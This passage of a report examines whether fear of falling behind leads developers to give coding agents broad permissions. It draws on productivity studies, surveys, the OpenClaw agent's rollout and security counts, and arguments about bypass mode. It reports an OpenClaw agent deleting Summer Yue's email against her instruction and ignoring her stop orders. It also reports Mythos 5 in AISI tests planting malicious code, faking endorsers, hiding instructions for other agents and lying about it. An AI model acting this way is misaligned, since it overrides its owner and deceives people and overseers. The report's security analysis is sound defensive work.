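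The extra code strained the people who had to review it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that got a review with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

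#### From code to finished software

Pull requests are only a step towards software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history, by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

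Releases, the finished versions sent to users, rose by only about 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for conversational assistants, with 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the gap to the human work that remains. For example, suppose a feature takes ten days, three for writing the code and seven for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If an agent makes the writing three times as fast, the feature takes eight days, and the team finishes 25 percent more features. Even if the writing took no time, the team would finish only 43 percent more.

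In JetBrains' full 2026 report, which IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) summarises in Chinese, 76 percent of regular AI users said they coded faster. But 58 percent of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42 percent said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

A developer who avoids agents will probably fall behind most on the measures that are easiest to count. If their employer ranks people by pull requests, this can hurt their career even if customers hardly notice the extra code that agents produce.

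None of these studies recorded permission settings, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on letting an agent act without approval. The closest evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found that moving from interactive to autonomous agents raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, an increase of about 17 percent. This is only a rough guide, because an autonomous agent can also work in a container or on a disposable machine, without access to the developer's laptop.

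## Fear of falling behind: surveys and personal accounts

Developers can worry about missing out even if they don't know how much others gain from coding agents. This worry is hard to measure because people use "FOMO" for several motives that only partly overlap, and most surveys about AI at work cover other topics.

### How psychologists measure FOMO

The original scale for fear of missing out (FOMO) comes from research on social media. In *Motivational, emotional, and behavioral correlates of fear of missing out*, Przybylski, Murayama and colleagues (2013) defined FOMO as a persistent worry that other people may be enjoying something worthwhile without you. They wrote 32 statements about such worries and asked 1,013 people, recruited and paid online, to rate how true each one was of them, from 1 ("Not at all true of me") to 5 ("Extremely true of me"). They dropped seven statements that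 fitted poorly with the rest, then kept the ten that best distinguished people with low, medium and high FOMO. A person's score is the average of their ten answers.

In a second study, 2,079 British adults of working age scored 1.89 on average, just below "Slightly true of me". Younger people tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.37 between FOMO and age.

The scale's statements are about events and conversations in a person's social circle, so it doesn't directly measure unease about coding agents. It also measures a lasting tendency, whereas a developer might feel left behind only for the week after a big launch.

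Young adults with more FOMO were more likely to read and write messages while driving, according to *Do you fear you are missing out?* (2013), a press release from the University of Essex. A developer who turns off permission prompts to keep up with others would similarly be giving up some safety to avoid missing out. But the driving result is only a correlation, and impulsiveness might explain both the FOMO and the texting.

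### Telling FOMO from other motives

A developer who says, "I have to use agents or I'll fall behind," might be afraid of losing their job, following a manager's wishes or acting on good evidence that agents save time. None of these is FOMO, though FOMO can occur alongside any of them. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would still feel uneasy if the other reason were removed.

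If a developer's unease would disappear once their employer guaranteed their job for five years, with or without agents, it is fear of losing the job. If they would still hate watching others build things that they aren't building, it is FOMO. Self-employed people come close to this situation because no employer can dismiss them. Simon Willison, who works for himself, told Business Insider that keeping up with new AI tools can be exhausting even without a boss, Entrepreneur reports. He was describing exhaustion rather than fear, though, and he also finds his job more fulfilling with AI.

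Marc Backes's manager isn't pushing him to use AI, but the engineer still says, "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind." Pressure from his manager can't explain that worry, but it could come from a fear that an engineer who falls behind may struggle to find the next job.

Suppose a developer works alone on a hobby project and never reads about AI. They do ten similar chores, five with an agent and five without, and find that the agent saves an hour each time. Continuing to use it would be a sound judgement even if nobody else did. Fear of missing out (FOMO) wouldn't be the reason, because it depends on what other people seem to be gaining.

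### Surveys about jobs and managers

The surveys that the press covered in October and November 2026 were mostly about jobs and managers. ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* describes one by the consultancy Adaptavist. ITPro's *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes* and ETV Bharat's *AI ਕੋਡਿੰਗ ਟੂਲ ਵਧਾਉਦੇ ਨੇ ਕੰਮ ਦੀ ਰਫ਼ਤਾਰ* (2026), an article in Punjabi, describe another by Atlassian, which makes work-planning software.

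The software company Harness commissioned a 2026 survey for its *State of Engineering Excellence*, and IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* reports the survey's result on performance reviews. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey also covered the fear of being replaced.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
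|---|---|---|
| Adaptavist | 1,000 developers in five countries | 37% fear losing their job if they don't use AI |
| Atlassian | More than 1,500 software professionals | 41% of developers sometimes use AI more than they need to because they feel it's expected |
| Harness | 700 practitioners and managers at large companies in five countries | 54% of developers fear performance evaluations linked to their AI use |
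| Stack Overflow | 30,903 developers in 169 countries | 17% are concerned that AI may replace them |

None of these results measures FOMO. Adaptavist's 37 percent refers to fear of dismissal, but Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reports it under a headline that says "most" developers have this fear. Hale (2026), in *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer*, gave the same figures four weeks later, apparently from the same survey, so the two articles shouldn't count as separate evidence.

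Stack Overflow's lower figure is consistent with Adaptavist's, because a developer may believe that AI can't do their job but that a colleague who uses AI could take it.

The survey Hale covers suggests that mid-career developers already feel more harm from AI than junior developers do. ITPro reports that 26 percent of early-career developers and 27 percent of experienced ones thought AI was hurting their progress, and that the share was higher among mid-career developers. Given the choice, 44 percent of mid-career developers would get rid of AI at work, compared with 31 percent of early-career developers. Hale's headline is about junior developers' fears for their long-term careers, and they may still worry more about the future.

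Atlassian's result comes closest to showing that pressure changes behaviour, because these developers say they use AI when they don't need to. Someone with FOMO would probably consider the extra use necessary, whereas these developers are responding to what they think their employer expects. Many have reason to think so. About six in ten respondents said their employer treated AI use as a measure of productivity, and ETV Bharat reports that 64 percent of leaders believed more use brought better results. Only 17 percent of developers said their organisation had put a clear AI strategy into practice, so some may be guessing what their managers want.

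The fear that Harness found may be more about being watched than about falling behind. Trevor Stuart, a Harness executive, points out that managers used to see only the pull request a developer submitted and can now see every keystroke.

Most of these sponsors sell products or services to software teams. Atlassian has a commercial interest in its conclusion that faster coding achieves little unless teams also fix how they plan and share information, because it sells planning software. The conclusion nevertheless agrees with what Demirer and colleagues found about releases.

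A survey by Coddy Tech, which offers coding lessons, deserves less weight. In July 2026 the company polled 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly, and 80 percent said their use had felt more like dependence than an advantage, News Anyway reports. Coddy benefits if developers worry that they rely too much on AI. News Anyway doesn't explain how Coddy found its respondents, and the sample of weekly users leaves out people who tried the tools and lost interest.

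In the same survey, 74 percent believed that heavy AI use made a raise or promotion more likely. That belief would be reasonable at a company that rewards heavy users.

### Curiosity and ways of working

Many developers mention other people, but not fear, when they explain how they started using agents. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others. Five of the 13 and 36 of the 99 had started out of curiosity after hearing about agents from colleagues and influencers.

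The same post can prompt both curiosity and FOMO. A curious person wants to know what the tool does and can drop it without feeling a loss, while a person with FOMO feels uneasy until they have caught up. The survey respondents were probably keener on AI than most developers, because Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub and only 6 percent of those they contacted responded. Some may also have preferred to call themselves curious rather than worried.

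Pressure also can't easily explain why people on the same team use AI so differently, since teammates usually face much the same demands from management. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) reports interviews with 54 developers from 27 teams, one frequent and one infrequent user of generative AI from each. It attributes the difference mainly to how developers approached the tool. Some treated it as a collaborator, experimented with it and adapted when it failed, while others treated it as a feature and soon gave up. FOMO can also differ between teammates, so the comparison doesn't rule it out as a cause.

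### Personal accounts

Personal accounts describe the worry in more detail than the surveys do, but they can't show how common it is. Realtid's Swedish article *Programmerare om att jobba med AI* reports that one programmer told Business Insider their first thought about a new AI tool is that they are now behind and must learn it as soon as possible. They said they feel a little panic at first, rather than excitement. This fits FOMO better than most of the survey answers do, because the unease starts before the programmer knows whether the tool is any good.

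Experts can feel this way too. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote on X that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools that had appeared over the previous year. His post only partly fits the psychologists' definition, because he was comparing himself mainly with what the tools seemed to make possible rather than with what other people were achieving.

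In *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race* (2026), Aaron Stannard, founder of the software company Petabridge, writes that he felt he had to "keep my agents busy" at all times or fall behind everyone else. From the start of 2026 he gave up nearly all his leisure except time with his children. In the last few weeks of this period, he worked weekends and missed church a couple of times. He launched a product called TextForge but did almost nothing to market it.

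After a few days off, Stannard let the agents sit idle and took a notebook to a chair far from his computer. He decided that the fear was "nonsense" and that someone had manufactured it, probably to sell AI inference, the running of models that vendors charge for. He lost his FOMO, but he still considers agents a huge improvement in productivity and thinks that learning to use them well is worth the time.

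To support his conclusion, Stannard notes that new app releases in Apple's App Store grew by 30 percent in 2025, while downloads grew by only 3 percent. This suggests that more software doesn't create much more demand, but it doesn't show that working faster is pointless. Even if total demand barely grows, a fast developer can still take customers from a slow one, which is what people who worry about falling behind are afraid of.

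Some developers struggle to stop using agents because they find the agents themselves compelling, rather than because of what other developers are doing. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, wrote about being unable to stop watching Claude Code reorganise a module at 2:47 in the morning, though he had no deadline. He compared agents to slot machines, with a thrill when they succeed and another when they fail, News Anyway reports.

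### Launches, success stories and who profits

Frequent launches can bring the worry back. A developer who has spent a month learning one agent may hear that a new one has made that knowledge obsolete. Realtid reports that the number of major AI models released each year has risen sharply, and that even experienced developers find it hard to keep up.

Public success stories can mislead people even when they are all true. Suppose 1,000 developers each get one spectacular result in every 100 working days and post about it. Someone who follows them all will see about ten such posts a day, compare them with their own ordinary day, and conclude that they are far behind. Some stories may also be exaggerated. Huang and colleagues mention people who claim to build huge programs with dozens of agents at once, and others who parody these claims because they are so hard to believe.

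Vendors can profit when worried developers run more agents, especially vendors that charge by the token. On a flat monthly plan, a heavy user costs the vendor more, but worry can still lead developers to subscribe. People who sell courses and advice about agents benefit too. Coddy's survey suggests that a company can also benefit from the opposite worry, that developers use AI too much.

None of this shows that a company created the fear. Stannard offers no direct evidence of that, and developers who compete for jobs and customers already have reasons to watch each other.

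### Does FOMO lead to broader permissions?

FOMO could plausibly lead developers to loosen their permission settings. Someone who feels that agents must always be busy won't want them waiting at permission prompts, especially when running several. About 82 percent of the developers in Adaptavist's survey regularly used more than one agent for a single task. But Stannard doesn't say what permissions his agents had, and auto mode or a cloud session could also have kept them working with few interruptions.

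None of these surveys and studies measured both FOMO and permission settings. Wu and colleagues came closest, finding a weak correlation between pressure to keep up and approving code without fully understanding it.

Huang and colleagues' field observations suggest that pressure to adopt agents doesn't always make people careless. They focused on developers who adopted AI because their workplace required it. All 13 kept some control over how the agent wrote the code, nine carefully reviewed every change, and two rejected packages the agent tried to install. But the developers knew researchers were watching, each observation lasted only 45 minutes, and a workplace requirement is a different kind of pressure from the fear of falling behind.

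Researchers could survey developers to test whether fear of falling behind is linked to giving agents broad permissions. They could reword the ten statements on the FOMO scale to be about coding tools, and ask separately about job fears, managers' demands and the time agents save. With participants' consent, they could read permission modes and "allow" rules from settings files, because people may forget a rule they saved months ago. They would also have to record whether each agent ran in a container or virtual machine.

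A study would need about 195 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, roughly the size that Wu and colleagues found for approving code, and nearly 800 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that FOMO led people to choose looser settings. Younger people, for example, tend to have more FOMO, and they might also choose looser settings because they have fewer production credentials to protect.

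An experiment could separate these explanations. Developers would work with an agent on a prepared machine for several hours and choose their own permission settings. Partway through, a randomly chosen half would read posts by people describing how much they had built with agents, and the rest would read equally long posts about something else. The posts wouldn't mention permissions, because readers might otherwise learn about bypass mode from them. Part of each participant's pay would depend on the work they had saved on the machine so far, so they would have something to lose without risking their own files.

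The researchers would then count how many people in each group turned on bypass mode or allowed every shell or interpreter command. If a quarter of the comparison group did so, about 330 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 35 percent. The researchers could also tell a random half of each group that participants would be ranked by output, to test the effect of an employer's target on the same people. A short FOMO questionnaire at the end would show whether the posts had made people feel left behind. If they hadn't, any difference in settings would need another explanation.

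## OpenClaw: a rush to install an agent with full access

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that, but many people quickly adopted OpenClaw and gave it broad access. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs continuously on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, browse the web, send email and run shell commands. According to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*, it also wakes at regular intervals to look for work, so it can act while its owner is asleep.

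OpenClaw is a general assistant, but some developers use it to run coding agents. Its home page quotes one developer who uses it to manage Claude Code and Codex sessions, test an app and open pull requests with fixes.

Its author is Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had spent 13 years building a company that made PDF software. He needed only an hour for the first version, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*

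### Full access by default

OpenClaw's default is a "YOLO mode" in which commands run on the user's machine without permission prompts, according to *Exec approvals*, part of its documentation for the May 2026 version. Claude Code users get much the same access only if they turn on bypass mode and, the first time, accept responsibility for what happens. OpenClaw defended the default in its security documentation as an intentional choice for installations with a single trusted owner.

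Even if the owner is trusted, the material the agent reads may not be trustworthy. If an agent reads its owner's email, anyone who has the address could send it a prompt injection.

Users could already restrict the agent by February, when release notes mentioned settings for approving commands. A screenshot from the same month shows a prominent user's agent running a series of commands while she tells it to stop, so at least one agent was running commands without its owner's approval. The May documentation doesn't show how the first release behaved.

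### The rush in early 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the first version, called Warelay |
| December 2025 to early January 2026 | He renames it Clawdis, then Clawdbot |
| 27 January | After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, he renames it Moltbot |
| 28 January | Moltbook, a social network for agents, opens; Cisco researchers report that a third-party skill for the agent secretly sent out data |
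| 30 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
| Mid-February | Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI and that a foundation will take over the project |
| 23 February | Summer Yue, a director at Meta, reports that her agent is deleting her email |
| 24 February | Version 2026.2.24 adds ways to stop the agent and more than a dozen security fixes |
| March | People in China queue for help installing it; Beijing restricts its use in state bodies |
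| 30 August | Version 2.0 makes installation easier |

The most widely quoted measure of OpenClaw's growth is its number of GitHub stars. ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents* (2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 by the end of January. Willison put the number at 196,000 in mid-February, by which time 600 people had contributed code. On 2 March, GitHub showed 247,000, so the project had gained more stars in one month than in its first two months.

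A star is a public bookmark, so these numbers measure attention, not how many people ran the software. Some developers also had OpenClaw without choosing it, because the altered version of Cline installed it on their machines in February.

In China, people called using the agent "raising a lobster", after its logo. *Lobster Boil* (2026) describes engineers from Tencent's cloud business helping students, retirees and office workers set up OpenClaw, and a thousand people queuing on one Friday. Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot released their own versions, and local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi announced grants for startups that built on it.

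In the same week as the queue, the Chinese government told state banks, government agencies and the families of military personnel not to use OpenClaw. The grants and the ban may be consistent, because a bank's computers give access to far more than a startup's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

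### Exposed installations and malicious skills

Security researchers began counting problems in OpenClaw almost as soon as it became popular. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* reports several early counts. Two papers, *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) and *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), report other counts for ClawHub, the marketplace where users share skills.

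| What they counted | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the software | 512, eight of them critical | Kaspersky, in a security audit |
| Publicly reachable installations with no login | Nearly 1,000 | Researchers whom TechRadar doesn't name |
| Exposed installations affected by one critical flaw | More than 17,500 | Researchers whom TechRadar doesn't name |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857, later 824 as the marketplace grew | Koi Research, in an audit |
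| Malicious skills on ClawHub | 335, with more than 5,700 skills on offer | Existing records, from an unnamed source |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | About 20% | Bitdefender |

The critical flaw in the third row, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal the token that controls an installation and run commands on the machine. The victim only had to click once. The project has since fixed the flaw. The 17,500 installations were open to attack, but the figure doesn't show how many of them were broken into.

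Counts of malicious skills range from about 6 percent of the marketplace to 20 percent. ClawHub was growing quickly, so the date of each count matters. The count of 335 is close enough to Koi's 341 that the two may cover mostly the same skills. The counts also depend on what researchers classify as malicious, and *ClawHub Security Signals* is largely about scanning tools that disagree on this.

Even the lowest figure is far above the one in 630 that researchers confirmed as malicious across several public registries. Attackers may have concentrated on ClawHub because it had so many new users, but the two counts may also be based on different standards of proof. The malicious skills that Koi found included fake installers and programs that stole passwords, and a user who installed one on a machine with the default settings had no permission prompt to protect them.

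*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (October 2026) examined security problems reported by OpenClaw's users and developers. The researchers started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues tagged as security problems, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues after checking them. They matched the reported problems to 59 types in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Most of OpenClaw's dangers therefore come from known types of weakness, but these can do more harm when a model with saved credentials acts on them. The researchers also collected 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer and concluded that no single fix would be enough.

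### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. She told a commenter quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* that the agent had handled a "toy inbox" well for weeks and that she had become overconfident.

In February she asked it to look at her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to, in an instruction Willison quotes in full. The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshot shows it planning to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

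At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. *Safety Last* (Landymore) reports that the agent told Yue it had binned and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. By the next week, a speaker at a technology congress was telling the audience that it had deleted her whole inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Archived email still exists, and most mail services keep binned email for a while, so she may have permanently lost little.

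#### Why the trial didn't carry over

Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarises older messages to save space, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

Suppose the model can hold 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test mailbox of 50 emails uses an eighth of the space, so the instruction stays in context. In a real inbox, the space runs out after 400 emails. However many times the agent handled the test mailbox correctly, its owner would learn nothing about what happens after compaction. To test that, Yue would have needed a mailbox as large as her real one, filled with expendable copies of emails.

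Her explanation fits what the agent did, but the evidence for it is her own account. A read-only login would have protected her even if she was wrong about the cause.

#### Why it didn't stop

A commenter told Yue that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the task. OpenClaw's harness checked for certain exact messages, and hers didn't match any of them, so they presumably went to the model as ordinary text. PC Gamer found it odd that she hadn't tried the word alone and wondered whether the incident was real.

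The project added new stop phrases almost immediately. The notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among them (OpenClaw, 2026), matching two of Yue's three orders. This supports her account of the failed commands, but not of the lost emails. A stop phrase still has to be the whole message, so someone who types "stop, that's my work email" may be relying on the model to stop.

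The same release fixed a problem for people who do use permission prompts. In some cases the prompt's text could differ from the command that would run, so a user could read it carefully and still approve a command they hadn't seen.

### What a separate computer protects

Yue was one of many people who kept OpenClaw on a computer of its own. Root.cz's *OpenClaw na Raspberry Pi* reports that people ran the agent on Mac minis because they were advised to keep it off devices full of private information, and that this contributed to a shortage of them. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes Karpathy's story that an Apple shop employee said the machines were "selling like hotcakes". This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some users took the risk seriously enough to spend several hundred euros on a separate computer.

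A separate computer protects the files and saved logins on the user's main one. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~` on a Mac mini that holds nothing else, the owner loses an afternoon setting the machine up again. But a separate computer doesn't protect the accounts the user connects to the agent. A writer for MacStories ran OpenClaw on his Mac mini and connected it to his Gmail, his music and his lights. Anyone who hijacked that agent could have read his email as easily as if it had been running on his laptop.

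Yue's case shows the same limit without an attacker. Keeping the agent on another machine didn't protect her emails, because they were on a mail server and the agent had permission to manage them. It also made the agent slower to stop, because she had to run to that machine. A container has the same limit, including the Docker container in which Willison runs OpenClaw on his Mac.

An owner could limit the damage much better by giving the agent its own accounts, such as a new email address to which the owner forwards selected messages. But the agent then couldn't do many of the jobs people want OpenClaw for, such as sorting the owner's inbox, which requires access to it.

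### Why people installed it

Buyers' public accounts mention several motives, often together. In *I Bought a Mac Mini to Try OpenClaw* (Humble), the author calls OpenClaw the most hyped AI tool of the year and writes that he "had to try it". That could be fear of missing out, but he also saw it as the missing part of a system for automating his chores, one of which took about an hour a week. He paid €590 for the computer and spent two days trying to get the agent running. If those were eight-hour days and the agent took over that chore completely, he would need 16 weeks to recover the time.

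Karpathy said he wanted to tinker with this kind of agent out of curiosity, but he was suspicious of OpenClaw itself. He was drawn to NanoClaw, a smaller alternative whose core code was short enough for him to understand. Two months earlier he had written about feeling behind as a programmer, so fear of missing out may have played some part, but he didn't give it as a reason.

The MacStories writer had put the agent to real use around his home. The testimonials on OpenClaw's site also describe real use, though the project chose which ones to display. The reports of queues in China most suggest a craze, but *Lobster Boil* describes who was in the queue without explaining why they came. Free help from an engineer could have drawn even people who were only mildly interested.

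So there is evidence of hype, curiosity and practical use, but not of how common each was. People who write about their purchases are also probably not typical buyers.

Fear of missing out could explain why someone installed OpenClaw in a hurry, but the agent's broad access came from the default settings. A curious retiree and a freelancer afraid of losing clients would both have ended up with an agent that could run commands without asking, unless they changed the settings. The people who bought a separate computer for the agent were responding to the same hype, but they limited what it could damage.

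### The defaults since version 2.0

OpenClaw is still under active development. Its *Release notes* (2026) describe a September version that supports GPT-6 Astra and resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart. They don't include user numbers, so it is unclear how many of the people who installed it in the spring still run it.

Full access remains the default in OpenClaw. As of October 2026, *Tool and agent permissions* describes full access with no sandbox as the standard pattern for a personal agent, while agents for families or workplaces get a sandbox and read-only tools. For coding agents, OpenClaw recommends an "auto" mode, which users have to select and which avoids asking a person about every command that the rules don't already allow.

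The optional sandbox is fairly strict. With Docker, commands have no network access by default, and OpenClaw refuses to share folders such as `.ssh` and `.aws` with the sandbox. To install a skill that ClawHub has marked as suspicious, users must now type the skill's name, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve". But OpenClaw doesn't itself block dangerous code when a user installs a skill or plugin, unless the user sets up a check.

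The OpenClaw project closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets around a permission rule, a login or the sandbox. That policy is sensible where such a boundary exists, but a default installation has no sandbox or permission prompt for an injected command to get around.

In January, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that the August release set out to simplify installation and rebuilt the browser app. The easier setup makes people with less technical knowledge more likely to run OpenClaw, but they still have to find and turn on the sandbox themselves.

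## Is pressure to keep up a good reason to grant broad permissions?

Pressure to keep up can explain why people rush to install an agent such as OpenClaw, but it doesn't by itself justify the access they grant. To justify that access, a developer would have to argue that the risk is small, that the gain is worth the risk, or that limiting the access would make no difference.

### Three excuses for skipping permissions

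In January 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI, criticised safety-minded people who let coding agents run unrestricted. The post, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, is named after the flag that starts bypass mode and examines three excuses for using it.

One excuse for giving agents today's level of access is that they aren't dangerous yet, since many people use them and nothing catastrophic has happened. The author largely accepts this for January 2026, but not as a lasting policy. If models improve a little every two months, no single release gives a developer an obvious reason to revisit a setting they chose a year earlier. The author argues that someone who can live with a small chance of losing all their files should say so explicitly, so that they notice when the chance or the possible loss grows.

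Another excuse is that the benefits outweigh the risks. The author agrees that agents are very useful and expects them to become more so. But the comparison is unreliable because the benefits are concrete and the risks are invisible. The abilities that make an agent more useful also let it do more damage. The author would first set hard limits on how much damage an agent can do, then get as much done as possible within them.

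This proposal to limit the blast radius only requires a developer to know what the agent can reach. Weighing benefits against risks requires the probability of an accident, which nobody can supply for a particular laptop. Suppose a freelance open-source developer decides she could bear to lose a day's work. She saves her project to GitHub every evening, gives the agent a copy in a container with no keys, and turns off the permission prompts. She doesn't have to estimate how often agents delete things. The proposal helps less when the job is repairing a production system. Any access that lets the agent help also lets it do serious harm, so the engineer still has to judge how likely an accident is.

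The last excuse is that only a far more capable AI matters. The author associates this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that such a system could kill everyone, and sets it out roughly as follows:

- Current models can't act with complete autonomy or improve themselves, so they can't cause a catastrophe.
- Someone will eventually build a system that can.
- No container or permission setting would hold that system.
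- Permission settings on a laptop therefore don't matter.

The author admits this is something of a strawman, since MIRI hasn't said that current models are harmless. The conclusion doesn't follow anyway, because the premises show at most that permission settings can't prevent extinction, and an agent can run malicious code or leak a key long before then. The author compares the excuse to ignoring asbestos in the roof because a hostile country has nuclear weapons.

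Some readers thought the post focused on the wrong risk. One reader had never seen anyone claim that generous permissions would doom humanity, and expected ruined computers and leaked data instead. According to the comments, one person's settings may also have too little effect to matter, though the forum's readers could help create demand for safer tools.

One reader raised a more practical objection, that Claude Code asks for 100 approvals an hour, and said they granted them without looking closely. Two others ran the agent in a container, and one of them said they used the flag there. The reader who expected ruined computers distrusted even a virtual machine if it ran on a computer its owner depends on, because agents are getting good at finding security holes.

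### "Not dangerous yet" after the summer of 2026

Pressure to keep up is a weaker excuse for granting broad permissions than it was in January. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database in April, and another deleted Guillemot's home folder in August. Both incidents were serious for the people involved, though neither was a catastrophe for the world.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve security challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

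In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent had apparently picked the project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the test, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). It invented people to endorse its code, emailed the maintainers and hid instructions for other people's coding agents. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to back up the denial.

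A maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, so the agent reached only that environment, and only briefly. AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically asked to.

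AISI's tests differed from ordinary work on a laptop in ways that matter:

| Condition | AISI's tests | Bypass mode on an unprotected laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A security challenge, which faulty instructions sometimes made look impossible to solve within the rules | Usually ordinary software work |
| Vendor's filters against cyberattacks | Off | Normally on |
| Internet access | Open, on purpose | Open, unless the developer limits it |
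| Accounts | The agent created its own | The developer's saved logins |
| Monitoring | A security team, which stopped the runs within an hour of the alert | Often only the developer |

This behaviour is much less likely on a laptop, because the agent's task and the missing filters contributed to it. AISI says it can't yet tell how often this would happen elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and disabled filters. But an agent on a laptop could publish bad code through the developer's account instead of inventing one, and there might be no security team to notice.

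AISI's explanation also supports the LessWrong author's warning about habits. AISI's staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and AISI says they didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A developer with a deadline can make the same mistake, since even a body whose job is to measure AI risk made it.

### The case for using the flag

Jim Fisher, in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, says he is more nervous about engineers who don't use the flag. Fisher, a founding engineer at the software company Granola, argues as follows:

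1. People who approve one harmless request after another stop judging them, so prompts give false comfort.
2. Companies don't approve their employees' scripts one by one. They give each employee an account, and each service refuses whatever that account isn't allowed to do.
3. These limits never get tired, and they work for agents too.
4. An engineer who insists on prompts must have credentials on the machine that they don't trust the agent with.
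5. Turning the prompts off forces the engineer to fix this, so it is the safer mode.

Anthropic's tester study supports the first step, but the last one fails. Claude Code will start in bypass mode even on a laptop full of administrator keys, so nothing forces an engineer to fix their credentials. Fisher imagines two colleagues, Bob, who uses permission prompts, and Alice, who uses the bypass flag, and expects Bob to cause the next production incident. He assumes that Alice has restricted her credentials. If she hadn't, she would be in more danger than Bob, because his prompts would catch at least some harmful actions.

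Restricting credentials also protects only the services that check them. The command `rm -rf ~` deletes a user's home directory without contacting any outside service, and narrow credentials wouldn't have helped in five of the six accidents compared earlier.

Fisher and the LessWrong author nevertheless both want developers to decide in advance what an agent can reach, and then let it work freely. But Fisher assumes that people who use the flag to skip permissions have prepared for it, while the LessWrong author has noticed people who let agents run completely unrestricted. Knowing the share of bypass sessions that run in isolation would settle the disagreement, but nobody has published that figure.

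*Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, a guide for researchers by the economist paulgp, takes the same position. It calls reflexive approvals "friction without protection" and says whether bypass mode is acceptable depends entirely on the environment, not on how much the user trusts the model.

### How luck makes a risk feel safe

A developer who has skipped permissions for a year without an accident may no longer feel that they are taking a risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar change at NASA and called it the normalization of deviance. People break with a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes the new standard.

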